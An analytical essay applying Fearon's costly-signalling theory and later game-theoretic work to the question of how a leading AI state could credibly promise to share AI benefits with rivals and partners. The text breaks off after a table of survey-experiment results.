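# Tying Hands and Sinking Costs: How a Leading AI State Could Make a Promise to Share Benefits Credible

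## Fearon's two signals and the promise to share AI benefits

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) can expect large economic and military gains, but also resistance. A rival may race to catch up, steal the leader's models, withhold materials that chip factories need or, at worst, attack before the gap grows too wide. A friendly state whose factories or laboratories the leader depends on may ask what it will get in return for its help. The leader can lower this resistance by offering these states a share of the gains. But most of the gains come later, when the leader is stronger and therefore has less reason to share them.

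Political scientists have studied similar promises in war and crisis diplomacy. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can back up its words. It can tie its hands, by arranging matters so that breaking its word will hurt it later, or it can sink costs, by spending money now that it can't recover whatever it does afterwards. Fearon modeled threats to fight, and much of the difficulty in applying his distinction to AI comes from the difference between a threat and a promise.

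### What a leader could offer

The offer is usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses the term for efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. A leader could share the inputs of AI development, such as computing power, datasets, training for engineers or information about how to build models. It could share access to finished systems through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or export finance. Or it could share the proceeds through a bigger aid budget, a global fund, or a bond that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends abroad.

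These options differ in how easily the leader can take them back. Chips installed in a partner's country stay there, and its engineers keep their skills. But the leader can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, and it can stop paying out money. Clare and colleagues point out that some arrangements would leave recipients dependent on the states at the frontier, which could use that dependence to influence them. They add that a leader with geopolitical aims might see this as an advantage. Recipients therefore have good reason to be wary of such arrangements.

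People argue for benefit sharing for several reasons, including faster development in poor countries and more technological independence for states without an AI industry. Clare and colleagues also list the strategic argument that the race may become less dangerous if losing it looks less bad. That argument works only if the likely losers believe they will receive their share.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out a well-known version of the plan to lead first and share afterwards in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Corr (2025) quotes the central passage in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. A coalition of democracies would secure a clear lead by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying authoritarian states chips and the machines that make them. It would then use AI for military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, while "offering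 to distribute the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot)" to a widening circle of countries that support it. Its worst adversaries, increasingly isolated, would end up better off if they stopped competing and took the same bargain. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. In Amodei's sequence, the adversary gives up competing when the coalition is already superior, which is also when the adversary can do least about a broken promise.

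O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a more institutional version. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and keep dangerous capabilities away from states outside the agreement. Sharing would compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments. O'Keefe wants a design that survives even if a recipient defects and keeps the chips and model weights (the files that hold a trained model). Members that break the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. He says less about what would make the leading states keep their promises. He does note that some in the Global South think the International Atomic Energy Agency's sharing programmes fell short of their aspirations, and that a credible and lasting source of money for the scheme still needs design work.

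In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to the United States' own national security interests. But even readers who think Amodei or O'Keefe has the right plan need to explain why anyone would believe the promise to share benefits.

### Fearon's two games

The idea of tying hands predates Fearon. After 1945 the United States had to persuade others that it would go to war for distant interests. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts that in the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling used the new field of game theory to work out how a state could make such commitments more believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) asks whether tying hands or sinking costs serves a government better.

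Tying hands and sinking costs are both costly signals, meaning actions costly enough to deter a sender that does not mean what it says. A promise alone does not show that a government is honest, because a dishonest government can make the same promise. In signaling models, each sender has a hidden "type", such as honest or dishonest, and a signal is useful if only the honest type will send it.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes Fearon's definitions of the two signals. A sunk-cost signal costs the state something "in the first place" but does not change how fighting compares with giving in if a challenge comes. A tied-hands signal raises the cost of backing down if a challenge comes, "but otherwise entails no costs if no challenge materializes". Fearon's example of tied hands is the audience cost, the penalty that voters and other domestic audiences impose on a leader who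 breaks a public commitment. His example of sunk costs is mobilising troops, which costs money up front.

Neither example is pure. Fearon thought there were few pure cases of sunk costs, and he argued that President Clinton's large mobilisation over Haiti had also created very significant audience costs. He separated the two signals to see how each works alone.

In Fearon's games, a state cares about some interest, and only it knows how much. It first chooses how large a signal to send. A potential challenger then sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the signalling state either fights or gives in.

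The two signals differ in when the signaller bears the cost, and some algebra shows why the timing matters. Let *m* be the size of the signal and *w* the signaller's expected payoff from fighting. The payoff from giving in, before any signal, is set at zero, so *w* is negative for a state that would rather back down.

- With sunk costs, the state has already paid *m*. Fighting now yields *w* − *m* and giving in yields −*m*. The difference is still *w*, so a state that would have given in before paying will give in after paying.
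- With tied hands, fighting yields *w* and giving in yields −*m*. The difference is *w* + *m*, and a large enough *m* turns a state that would have backed down into a state that fights.

One of Fearon's two main results from the full versions of these games is that leaders never bluff with either signal. In equilibrium, meaning a pattern of play that no side gains by departing from, no leader sinks costs or ties his hands and then gives in when challenged. With tied hands, a resolved state expects never to suffer the penalty, so it loses nothing by sending the largest signal it can. A smaller signal would therefore reveal weakness, and a bluffer would have to send the largest signal too and risk the whole penalty. With sunk costs, a bluffer would have to spend as much as a state that cares more about the prize and is ready to fight for it.

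The other result is that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war, as judged before anyone has moved. The payoffs suggest this is because leaders who sink costs lose them even when the signal works and nobody challenges, whereas leaders who tie their hands lose nothing in that case. If a challenge does come, a state that has tied its hands will fight over things it might otherwise have let go, because backing down would now hurt it more.

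These results concern ideal types and do not carry over cleanly to mixtures of them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled military moves that both cost money and alter the sender's chances in a war, and found that bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium. Fearon himself left open why the logic that rules out bluffing in his model does not operate in every real case. Almost anything an AI leader could do to back its promise would also be a mixture, so the no-bluff result is a poor reason to trust that promise.

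### Two reasons to doubt a promise

A rival may not believe the leader's offer, either because it doubts the leader's intentions or because it doubts that intentions will matter once the balance of power has shifted. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the standard treatment of both doubts. Because war is destructive, some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon asks what stops rational governments from reaching it.

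One obstacle to a peaceful deal is the information problem. Each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. The other obstacle, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, arises when both governments would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would have an incentive to break it. Fearon applies this to the old idea that a declining power may attack a rising one before it is too late. The rising state does not want a war while it is still relatively weak, so it has reason to offer concessions, now and in the future, that would make an attack pointless. Fearon argues that such a deal fails because states cannot write enforceable contracts, and he traces preventive war to this inability, not to the growth in power as such.

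Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sharpens the separation by studying bargaining in which neither side is uncertain about anything. In his simplest model, two states divide something worth 1. One of them would win a war with probability *p*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the value, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that state. If the other side offers this much, it keeps 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), which is *d* more than the (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it would expect from war. With full information and a fixed balance of power, the other side therefore always does better by making this offer than by fighting.

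The balance of power can shift during an AI race, as in this example with invented numbers. The gains to divide are worth 1 each year, for this year and ten more, and an all-out contest would destroy a fifth of them for good. This year the rival would win such a contest half the time, so fighting now would secure it an expected 0.4 a year, or 4.4 in total. From next year on, the leader's systems will have cut the rival's chance of winning to one in twenty, and fighting will be worth only 0.04 a year to it. The leader could hand over all of this year's gains, but in each later year it will pay no more than the 0.04 needed to keep the rival from fighting, so the rival would get at most 1.4 in total. A steady 0.4 a year would leave the rival no worse off than war and the leader better off. The leader would gladly promise this, but both sides know it would cut the payments to 0.04 after the first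 year.

Powell makes the general point in similar terms. When the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the once-weak bargainer "is certain to want to renege", and the other side, foreseeing this, uses its strength while it still has it. An AI leader is a weak bargainer in Powell's sense for as long as others can still do it serious harm, though it may not look like one.

Learning more about the other side does not solve this problem, and can make matters worse. Powell's historical case is Britain before the Second World War. For most of the 1930s, Britain and France were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made a series of growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, with war approaching, Britain became more certain of what he wanted and concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

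The two signals line up with the two problems, though not symmetrically. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reads Fearon's pair as a distinction between commitment, which is what tying hands provides, and signalling, which is what sinking costs provides. For a promise to share, let *g* be what the leader would gain, when the payment falls due, by keeping the money. If it sank a cost of *s* at the start, breaking its word gives it *g* − *s* and keeping its word gives it −*s*. The gain from breaking is still *g*. A sunk cost can reveal something about what the leader wants today, and so help with the information problem, but it does nothing to the temptation later. (A payment that also strengthens the recipient is another matter, since it changes what the recipient can do if the promise fails. That effect comes from the transfer and not from the signal.)

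A penalty *k* for breaking the promise does change the later choice. If *k* is larger than *g*, even a leader that never meant to share will do so once it has promised. And because *k* falls only on promise-breakers, a leader that plans to renege has a reason to avoid the commitment, so a leader's willingness to commit is some evidence that it intends to share. Tying hands can therefore address both problems. But the condition is demanding, because *k* has to exceed *g* when the payment falls due, not when the promise is signed. If the leader's advantage has become overwhelming by then, *g* may have grown enormously, and the voters, allies or trading partners who were supposed to impose *k* may no longer be able to.

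### When the threat becomes a promise

Fearon's signaller wants others to believe it will fight. A leader offering benefits wants others to believe it will be generous, or at least that it will not exploit them. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, calls the first situation coercive bargaining and the second reassurance, and argues that credible signals are systematically harder to send in reassurance.

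As a state grows more powerful, its threats become more credible and its promises less so. If a rising state threatens to fight over a disputed territory, the threat gains credibility with time because the state becomes more willing to fight as it grows stronger. If it promises to respect the interests of others, it has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its real aims, because hostility would provoke opposition and might end its rise. Even a hostile state will therefore behave well early on and change course once it is no longer constrained, so a rising state's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do once it is dominant.

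Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s. It had not yet shown any significant wish to overturn the existing order, but some American observers saw that a China with hostile aims would have acted the same way, because cooperation kept its economy growing and helped it avoid containment. They could not tell whether its aims were hostile, so the United States hedged. AI may reverse the roles. If the United States is pulling ahead, Chinese observers can apply the same reasoning to American offers, even if they do not think ill of the present administration.

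Sincere and insincere states alike bear sunk costs, but a pure tied-hands signal places no burden on a sincere state, which keeps its word and so never incurs the penalty. Yoder finds that pure hand-tying is widely available in coercive bargaining, mainly through audience costs. In reassurance, most of the signals that scholars have identified also contain a sunk cost. These signals include cutting one's forces, passing up easy expansion, signing arms control agreements, buying less efficient defensive weapons, opening one's economy, and paying for international institutions. Many of them leave even a well-meaning state more exposed, either to the state it is trying to reassure or to third parties. For instance, an arms control or trade agreement has to favour the other side to be convincing, because a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself.

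An AI leader would soon face this problem. Handing a rival chips or technical knowledge is more convincing than handing it a revocable subscription because the rival could use them to catch up or build weapons. A sincere leader might decline that risk and offer something smaller, which a leader that plans to exploit its lead can easily copy. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which both types act alike and the rival learns nothing about their intentions from the signal. In a separating equilibrium, the sincere type does something the insincere type will not, so the rival can tell them apart.

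A president could stake his reputation on sharing, but Yoder doubts that audience costs would make this promise as credible as they make threats. Publics tend to value a reputation for toughness, so a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to an adversary. Experiments have found audience costs to be weaker for assurances than for threats, or missing altogether. With AI benefits, the voters who are supposed to punish the broken promise would also often be the people who get to keep the money. Allies can punish a breach too, but only if the leader still values them, they have somewhere else to go, and they disapprove of the breach. They may not disapprove when the promise was made to a common rival, which makes them a poor guarantee for it.

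Fearon had doubts about tying hands over long periods. In a passage that Yoder quotes, he observed that leaders and circumstances change, so a commitment about the distant future is less closely tied to the leader who made it than a pledge made in a crisis. He thought this could leave sunk-cost signals as "the only feasible options". This is a problem for a promise to share AI benefits, because the benefits may arrive years later, under another government. Hand-tying is weakest in that situation, but the commitment problem is also at its worst, and sinking costs cannot solve it.

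Yoder points out that an observer often cannot tell which of a state's interests explains a cooperative act, and that when states try to reassure others, a hostile state has every incentive to keep its motive unclear. For example, cheap access to American AI systems could reflect a settled intention to share, but it could equally reflect a wish to take market share from China, which Clare and colleagues list among the possible reasons for sharing. The recipient sees the same low price in either case, and only the intention to share would outlast the competition.

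Yoder still allows that reassurance is possible. Transparency and institutions can help under limited conditions, and a declining state can make misrepresentation less rewarding by hedging slightly against the rising state whatever that state does. But in his analysis, a state has a reason to reassure another only while the other can protect itself in ways that harm the first state. This condition matters greatly for an AI leader, which would lose that reason once other states could no longer protect themselves in such ways.

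### Four kinds of cost

A sender that sinks costs bears them now, whatever it does later, while one that ties its hands bears a cost later and only if it breaks its word. Quek noticed that timing and contingency are separate properties that can combine in four ways, and he added the two missing combinations. The sender bears an installment cost in the future whatever it does. It bears a reducible cost now but can offset it, in whole or in part, by keeping its word.

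| | The cost is the same whatever the leader does later | The cost depends on whether the leader keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | **Sunk cost.** The leader pays for a data centre in a partner country and cannot recover the money. | **Reducible cost.** The leader builds computing capacity for foreign users, which earns back its price only if it lets them in. |
| **Later** | **Installment cost.** The leader is irrevocably bound to pay that data centre's electricity bills for fifteen years. | **Tied-hands cost.** The leader signs a treaty under which its allies stop supplying chip-making machines if it withholds the promised share. |

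Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. The money spent on building it is a sunk cost, and the upkeep is an installment cost. The upkeep is substantial, at about $260 million a year for a single NATO base by his estimate, compared with $384 million in total for the special infrastructure that holds nuclear weapons at existing European airbases. Announcing a base creates no sunk cost, because until construction starts the sender has only said that it will bear the costs. Plans for AI infrastructure abroad are easy to mistake for sunk costs in the same way, since the amount announced at a signing has seldom been spent.

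Some installment costs are fixed, for example because tearing down a facility would cost more than running it, but others are payments that the sender could stop. Quek observes that stoppable payments create a commitment problem and may need some form of tied hands to support them. A leader that promises an annual share of its AI revenue faces this problem. Each payment is evidence of good faith up to that date, but the next one is still a promise. With reducible costs, by contrast, the leader pays up front and recovers its money by delivering the benefits. A deposit that the other side returns as the benefits arrive would belong in the same cell of the table.

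The table classifies signals by what they cost the leader. It leaves out whether the other side can see the cost and how large the cost will look to a leader that has pulled far ahead. A secret budget line reassures nobody because the other side can't see it. A penalty of $10 billion may restrain a government that stands to gain $5 billion by breaking its word, but it will not restrain one that stands to gain $1 trillion. Judging a promise to share, whether by a government or a company, therefore requires finding out what the other side could observe when the leader made the promise, and what still bound the leader once it no longer needed the other side.

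## A 2026 model of promises made before overwhelming advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a leading state that makes a promise while other states can still hurt it, and must decide whether to keep the promise once they no longer can. Patell works at GovAI and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. The paper is not about sharing benefits, but a promise to share them would also come due after rivals had lost their leverage, so the same model can describe it if the reader interprets the numbers carefully.

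Patell and Guest worry about preventive war. A rival may come to believe that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. If the rival also expects the United States to use this advantage to end the rival's existence as an independent state, it may attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war. Their argument requires only that a rival might believe the advantage is coming, and they do not claim that such an advantage is possible. To gain it, the leader would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions.

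### The game and its payoffs

The model reverses Fearon's games because the signaller wants to show restraint. Only State A, the leader, knows whether it is sincere or an exploiter ("restrained" or "aggressive" in the paper). It first chooses how large a signal to send. State B, the rival, sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack harms both sides and ends the game. If the rival waits, the leader gains its decisive advantage and then chooses whether to exploit it.

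Once the rival decides to wait, it has no further move. In Fearon's games, a bluffer may send a costly signal and still face a challenge, and it must then fight a damaging war or back down. In this model, an exploiter meets no more resistance after the rival waits, because a decisive advantage makes fighting nearly risk-free for the exploiter.

For benefit sharing, *V*, the gain from exploiting the advantage, is the value to the leader of keeping the share it promised to hand over. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each side loses 10 in a conflict, keeping the share is worth 100 to an exploiter, and the rival loses 50 if the leader breaks its promise. As in Patell and Guest's model, a sincere leader gains nothing by breaking its word. The table gives the leader's payoffs when the signal has size *m*.

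| | Exploiter, tied hands | Sincere leader, tied hands | Exploiter, sunk cost | Sincere leader, sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The rival attacks** | −10 | −10 | −10 − *m* | −10 − *m* |
| **The rival waits and the leader breaks its promise** | 100 − *m* | −*m* | 100 − *m* | −*m* |
| **The rival waits and the leader keeps its promise** | 0 | 0 | −*m* | −*m* |

The rival scores −10 if it attacks, −50 if it waits and the leader breaks the promise, and 0 if it waits and the leader keeps it. Without any signal, the rival will attack if it puts the chance of a broken promise above 20 percent, because its expected loss from waiting is then greater than 10.

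### Why a penalty can work

Suppose the leader ties its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. Once it has its advantage, an exploiter gets 100 minus the penalty by breaking the promise and 0 by keeping it. If the penalty is at least 100, even an exploiter will keep the promise, so the rival can safely wait.

Both kinds of leader will accept this penalty, because neither will go on to break its word and incur it, whereas refusing would bring an attack and a loss of 10. In this pooling equilibrium the rival can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to, because the penalty makes even an exploiter prefer to keep its promise later.

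The threat of preventive war also makes a leader's willingness to accept a penalty much weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be without that threat. If the penalty is only 60 and signing keeps the rival from attacking, an exploiter can sign, wait for its advantage, break its word and gain 40, whereas it would lose 10 by refusing to sign. The rival should therefore give more weight to the size of the penalty than to whether the leader signs.

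Patell and Guest find one case in which signing reveals the leader's type. An exploiter may fear leaving its advantage unused, for example because the rival could then build powerful AI and erase the lead. If it expects to lose at least 10 this way, and the penalty is at least 110, it would rather fight now than sign. Only a sincere leader then signs, so the rival learns which type it faces, but an exploiter goes to war. This case is plausible, since Yoder reports a consistent finding in models of reassurance that the greediest states press their demands at once, even if this provokes damaging opposition.

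### Why a payment fails

Suppose the leader sinks a cost of *m* at the start. The payment is useful to the rival only if a sincere leader would make it and an exploiter would not. So assume the rival waits if the leader pays and attacks if it does not.

An exploiter that pays *m* ends up with 100 − *m*, and one that refuses ends up with −10, so it will pay anything below 110. A sincere leader that pays ends up with −*m*, because it keeps its promise and gains nothing beyond peace. It also ends up with −10 if it refuses, so it will pay at most 10. No amount is both low enough for the sincere leader to pay and high enough to deter the exploiter.

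Under this rule, a larger payment can be a worse sign than a smaller one. Both kinds of leader would pay 8, but only an exploiter would be willing to pay 50, so a rival that demanded 50 as proof of good faith would refrain from attacking only if the leader were an exploiter. Changing the cost of conflict does not help. If that cost is *c*, the sincere leader will pay up to *c* and the exploiter up to *V* + *c*, so the exploiter will always pay up to *V* more.

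Fearon's games have a different result because the state that cares more about the prize also gains more from being left alone, so it will accept higher costs to show that it is serious. In this game, the exploiter gains more from being left alone. Of the two kinds of cost that Quek added, installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs, while reducible costs can work as penalties do.

Patell and Guest still give sunk costs an indirect role. Voters who would care little about a broken promise to a foreign rival may be angrier if their government has also wasted a large sum on it, so a payment could increase the penalty for breaking the promise. This would be a tied-hands effect, and its size would depend on how voters react.

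Fuerst (2010) reached much the same conclusion about sunk costs in an earlier model of power shifts. *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* found them "of no strategic value", but found that a rising state could reassure a declining one by staking its reputation on a promise or by taking steps to limit its own gain in power. These steps reduced the commitment problem rather than revealing private information. Fuerst is more hopeful than Patell and Guest, because he expects rising states to avert preventive action often. In one of his cases, West Germany between 1949 and 1955, the government reassured France because it feared preventive action, and France in turn accepted limited German rearmament. But West Germany was never about to escape the reach of its neighbours and their allies, so the case provides little evidence about a leading state that is.

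### When the gains outgrow the penalty

The tied-hands result depends on the size of *V* when the leader makes its choice. Suppose the leader and its rival agree on a penalty of 100, but by the time the leader has its advantage, AI has raised the value of the promised share to 1,000. An exploiter would then gain 900 by breaking its promise, and the penalty would have to be ten times as large to deter it. A rival that foresees this growth has reason to distrust the agreement from the start.

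Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Those who are supposed to impose the penalty may also lose their leverage over the leader. Foreign governments usually punish a state in later dealings with it, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would fall to zero, since a country that could have prospered and been admired would lose something by ruling as a tyrant. They doubt just as much that the remaining penalty would make the promise credible.

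The growth that tempts the leader to break its promise can also make the rival less willing to risk waiting. Patell and Guest do not work this out, but it follows from their payoffs. If the rival's loss from a broken promise also grows tenfold, from 50 to 500, while its loss from attacking stays at 10, it will wait only if the chance of a broken promise is at most 2 percent.

One answer is to set the penalty as a multiple of what the leader withholds, so that it grows with the temptation to withhold. But somebody still has to collect it. A penalty of 200 that the leader expects to escape half the time deters it no more than a penalty of 100 that it is sure to face, and a leader that can overpower the collector may expect to escape every time.

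Patell and Guest therefore discuss penalties that nobody would have to enforce. Under what they call automatic degradation, some key US assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, would be locked or destroyed if there were evidence that the United States had struck first. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant notified the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. For a promise to share benefits, the trigger could be a missed payment, which is much easier to establish than a first strike. The leading state could still build new systems outside the scheme, and a false alarm could be disastrous. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a penalty today, and they are not sure that it should.

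They also consider removing the option to exploit altogether, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country. But the rival would have to know that the systems it has heard about really carry this limit, that nobody has since removed it, and that no secret system exists without it. The leader would struggle to prove any of this while protecting its technical secrets, and checking for secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. The counterpart for benefit sharing is simpler, because the leader cannot later withhold what the recipient already has and can run without help.

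### When the leader changes

So far the model has kept the leader's type fixed. In practice, elections and appointments bring in people with other aims, and leaders already in office may change their minds once a decisive advantage comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They add that no official has ever held power on this scale, so a rival has no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

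The calculation starts by assuming the rival is certain that the present leader is sincere. The probability that a sincere leadership turns exploitative between the promise and the advantage is *p*. The rival's expected loss is 50*p* if it waits and 10 if it attacks. It therefore waits only if *p* is at most 10/50, or 20 percent, and above that it attacks even though it believes the leader is sincere.

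This limit can be tight. If the chance of a turn were 5 percent each year, it would add up to about 19 percent over four years and 23 percent over five. A rival could accept a promise due within one presidential term but have to reject the same promise if it were due a year or two later.

The formula assumes that a leader who turns exploitative will break the promise. Patell and Guest present this type shift as something that can undo the tied-hands equilibrium. But in that equilibrium the penalty is at least as large as an exploiter's gain, so a new, exploitative leader who still faced it would keep the promise, and *p* would not matter. The type shift threatens the promise when the penalty applied only to the old leader personally, or when the successor expects to gain more than the penalty takes away. It most weakens signals that only show what the present leader is like, because a rival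 could be right about the president it dealt with and still lose its share under the next one.

Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and keeping up regular diplomacy, so that the rival gets fresh evidence about the leader's aims. They recognise that diplomatic assurances are easy to give, and that a record from ordinary times may not predict how an official would behave with a decisive advantage. Continuing diplomacy still has some value under this model, since it could warn the rival of a change in the leader's aims while the rival can still respond.

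### Which assumptions carry the result

The finding that no payment can separate sincere leaders from exploiters depends on the assumption that a sincere leader gains only peace from the rival's trust. That assumption is natural for a promise not to destroy someone, but a leader that shares AI benefits may gain more, such as open markets, joint projects or steady supplies from the states it shares with.

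A small extension, not in Patell and Guest's paper, allows for this. Suppose a sincere leader gains *S* from being trusted and then keeping its promise. It ends up with *S* − *m* if it pays and −10 if it refuses, so it will pay up to *S* + 10. The exploiter, as before, will pay anything below *V* + 10. A payment can separate the two if *S* is at least *V*. With *S* at 120 and *V* at 100, a sincere leader is willing to make any payment from 110 to 130 and an exploiter has no reason to, so the rival learns which it is facing.

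The condition is harder to meet than it looks because *S* includes only gains that depend on keeping the promise. If a partner supplies chip-making machines before the leader has its advantage, an exploiter benefits from them too, so they raise what both types of leader will pay by the same amount. Only trade and cooperation after the leader could have done without them count towards *S*. If AI then raises *V* to 1,000, this later cooperation must also be worth 1,000 to a country that may by then produce most things better at home. Even if the condition holds, the payment reveals only the leader's type at the time, and the 20 percent limit on a later change of type still applies.

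Patell and Guest also assume that the rival would lose more from exploitation than from a conflict. That may well be true for a state that fears for its survival, but hardly any government would start a war with a nuclear power over a missed payment. If the rival would lose 8 from a broken sharing promise and 10 from a conflict, it would wait regardless of what the leader signalled. Fuerst argues more generally that when a power shift is small compared with the losses from preventive action, the declining state has no reason to act and the rising state has no reason to reassure it. A promise to share therefore helps to prevent war mainly where the rival believes its security depends on its share.

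States can also resist in ways that are less damaging than war. A partner that makes essential equipment, for example, can stop selling it. If each side loses 2 this way instead of the 10 it would lose in a war, and the partner still loses 50 from a broken promise, the partner will cooperate only if it puts the chance of a broken promise at 4 percent or less. Because a state that loses less by resisting needs to accept less doubt, a leader might find that a supplier it regards as a friend demands stronger guarantees than a rival whose only alternative is war. The penalty needed to bind an exploiter is 100 in either case.

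The model understates how hard it is to make a promise to share credible. A restrained government gives up nothing it wants by leaving its rivals alone, but a government that shares gives up money or technology, perhaps every year, and even a sincere one will have other uses for it. If withholding the share is worth 30 to a sincere government under pressure at home, that government too may need to face a penalty of 30 to keep its word. The model also treats the leader as a single actor, although companies develop most American AI and would earn much of the income. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy what it needs from the companies, and that rivals may see the two as one actor anyway. This reply works well for a promise about the use of force, since governments command armies, but less well for a promise to share company revenue, which the government would first have to tax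 or otherwise obtain.

### What a rival's doubts change

The rival in the game knows that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest consider this the hardest case rather than the most realistic one. A real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. It may also think the advantage would be temporary, so the leader would only have to show restraint until the rival caught up. Each doubt makes waiting more attractive to the rival and reduces how much reassurance the leader has to provide.

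The effect can be large in the numerical example. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that this leader will get it. The leader then has a 30 percent chance of gaining the advantage. A rival certain that the leader would gain the advantage would attack if it thought the chance of the leader exploiting it was above one in five. At 30 percent, the rival will wait even without a signal as long as it thinks the chance that the leader would exploit the advantage is no more than two in three, because the overall risk of exploitation is then at most 20 percent. A signal too weak to satisfy a rival in the hardest case may therefore be enough here.

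Signals can affect these doubts as well. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons under Special Access Programs, secrecy arrangements that limit even what Congress hears. Patell and Guest suggest opening AI-derived programmes to more oversight as a sign of restraint, but warn that this could also lead a rival to expect new AI weapons. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance of a decisive advantage and a 60 percent chance of being exploited if that happens. Its overall risk is 18 percent, and it waits. If a signal lowers its estimate of exploitation to 40 percent but raises its estimate of an advantage to 60 percent, the risk rises to 24 percent, and the rival attacks. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this danger because the signal would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That seems right for a change in oversight rules, but it is less obvious for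 a government that suddenly offers the world a share of enormous AI profits, since the offer implies that the government expects them.

Other formal work supports a middle position. Yoder cites models in which signals of good intent remain informative enough as power shifts that states with compatible goals avoid preventive war. But when the shift is large, the signals often don't fully distinguish these states from those with incompatible goals, and the result is damaging conflict short of war. For AI, this could mean export controls, espionage and a faster race.

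### Fearon's remark about long horizons

Patell and Guest find that sunk costs are poorly suited to demonstrating restraint, but that a large enough penalty can work. This seems to conflict with Fearon's remark, quoted by Yoder, that sunk costs may be the only feasible signals over long horizons.

The two claims answer different questions. Fearon asks which signals a government can still send when its promise will not be tested for decades and someone else will be in office by then. Patell and Guest ask what a signal would achieve if the government could send it. A payment may be the only signal available even if the rival learns very little from it. The rival may need a penalty, but the government may be unable to offer one because nobody can guarantee that it will apply to a future government.

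The senders also differ. A state that wants others to believe it will defend a distant region gains more from being believed if it truly cares about the region, so it will accept a larger sunk cost than a bluffer would. In terms of the extension above, *S* is at least as large as *V*, and sunk costs are informative. In Patell and Guest's game, *S* is zero and *V* is very large. Fearon's advice therefore suits a leader whose gains from lasting cooperation at least match what it could gain by cheating, but it misleads a rival facing a leader that expects a decisive advantage.

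A leader in AI could have both problems at once, with penalties that lapse and payments that reveal little. But Fearon's doubt about tying hands applies less when the penalty falls on the state no matter who governs it, such as the loss of assets outside its control, or when the wait is short. If the chance of a change of heart is 5 percent a year, a rival that receives its share within two years faces a risk of just under 10 percent, about half of what it could accept in the example.

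## Experiments and alliance data on whether costly signals are believed

In Fearon's games and in Patell and Guest's, the other side sees the signal and knows what it costs. A real government that receives a promise has to work out whether the leader has accepted a cost, how much that cost hurts the leader, and why the leader accepted it.

The motive is usually the hardest part of a sunk payment to see. Yoder gives the example of China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and its Belt and Road programme of building projects abroad. Other governments can see that China has spent the money, but it may have done so to displace the United States and gain leverage over its neighbours, or for ordinary economic reasons. The projects may even supplement US-led institutions.

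With tied hands, the motive matters less because a large enough penalty gives even an insincere leader a reason to keep the promise. But the penalty comes only if the leader breaks the promise, so a foreign government has to guess whether, for example, American voters would punish a president for doing so.

Political scientists have used experiments and alliance records to test parts of this problem. Most of the evidence concerns threats rather than promises, and much of it comes from surveys in which respondents, usually Americans, reacted to an invented crisis. None of the experiments described here involved a promise to share AI, so they apply to such a promise only by analogy. The analogy is closest for the experiments on broken commitments to peace.

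### How large a cost has to be

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Quek then randomly assigned each person one kind of cost at one of three levels, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). In the sunk-cost version, for example, respondents read that X had incurred a cost of 0, 2 or 10 that it could not recover whatever it did next. Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

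| Kind of cost | Costless (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

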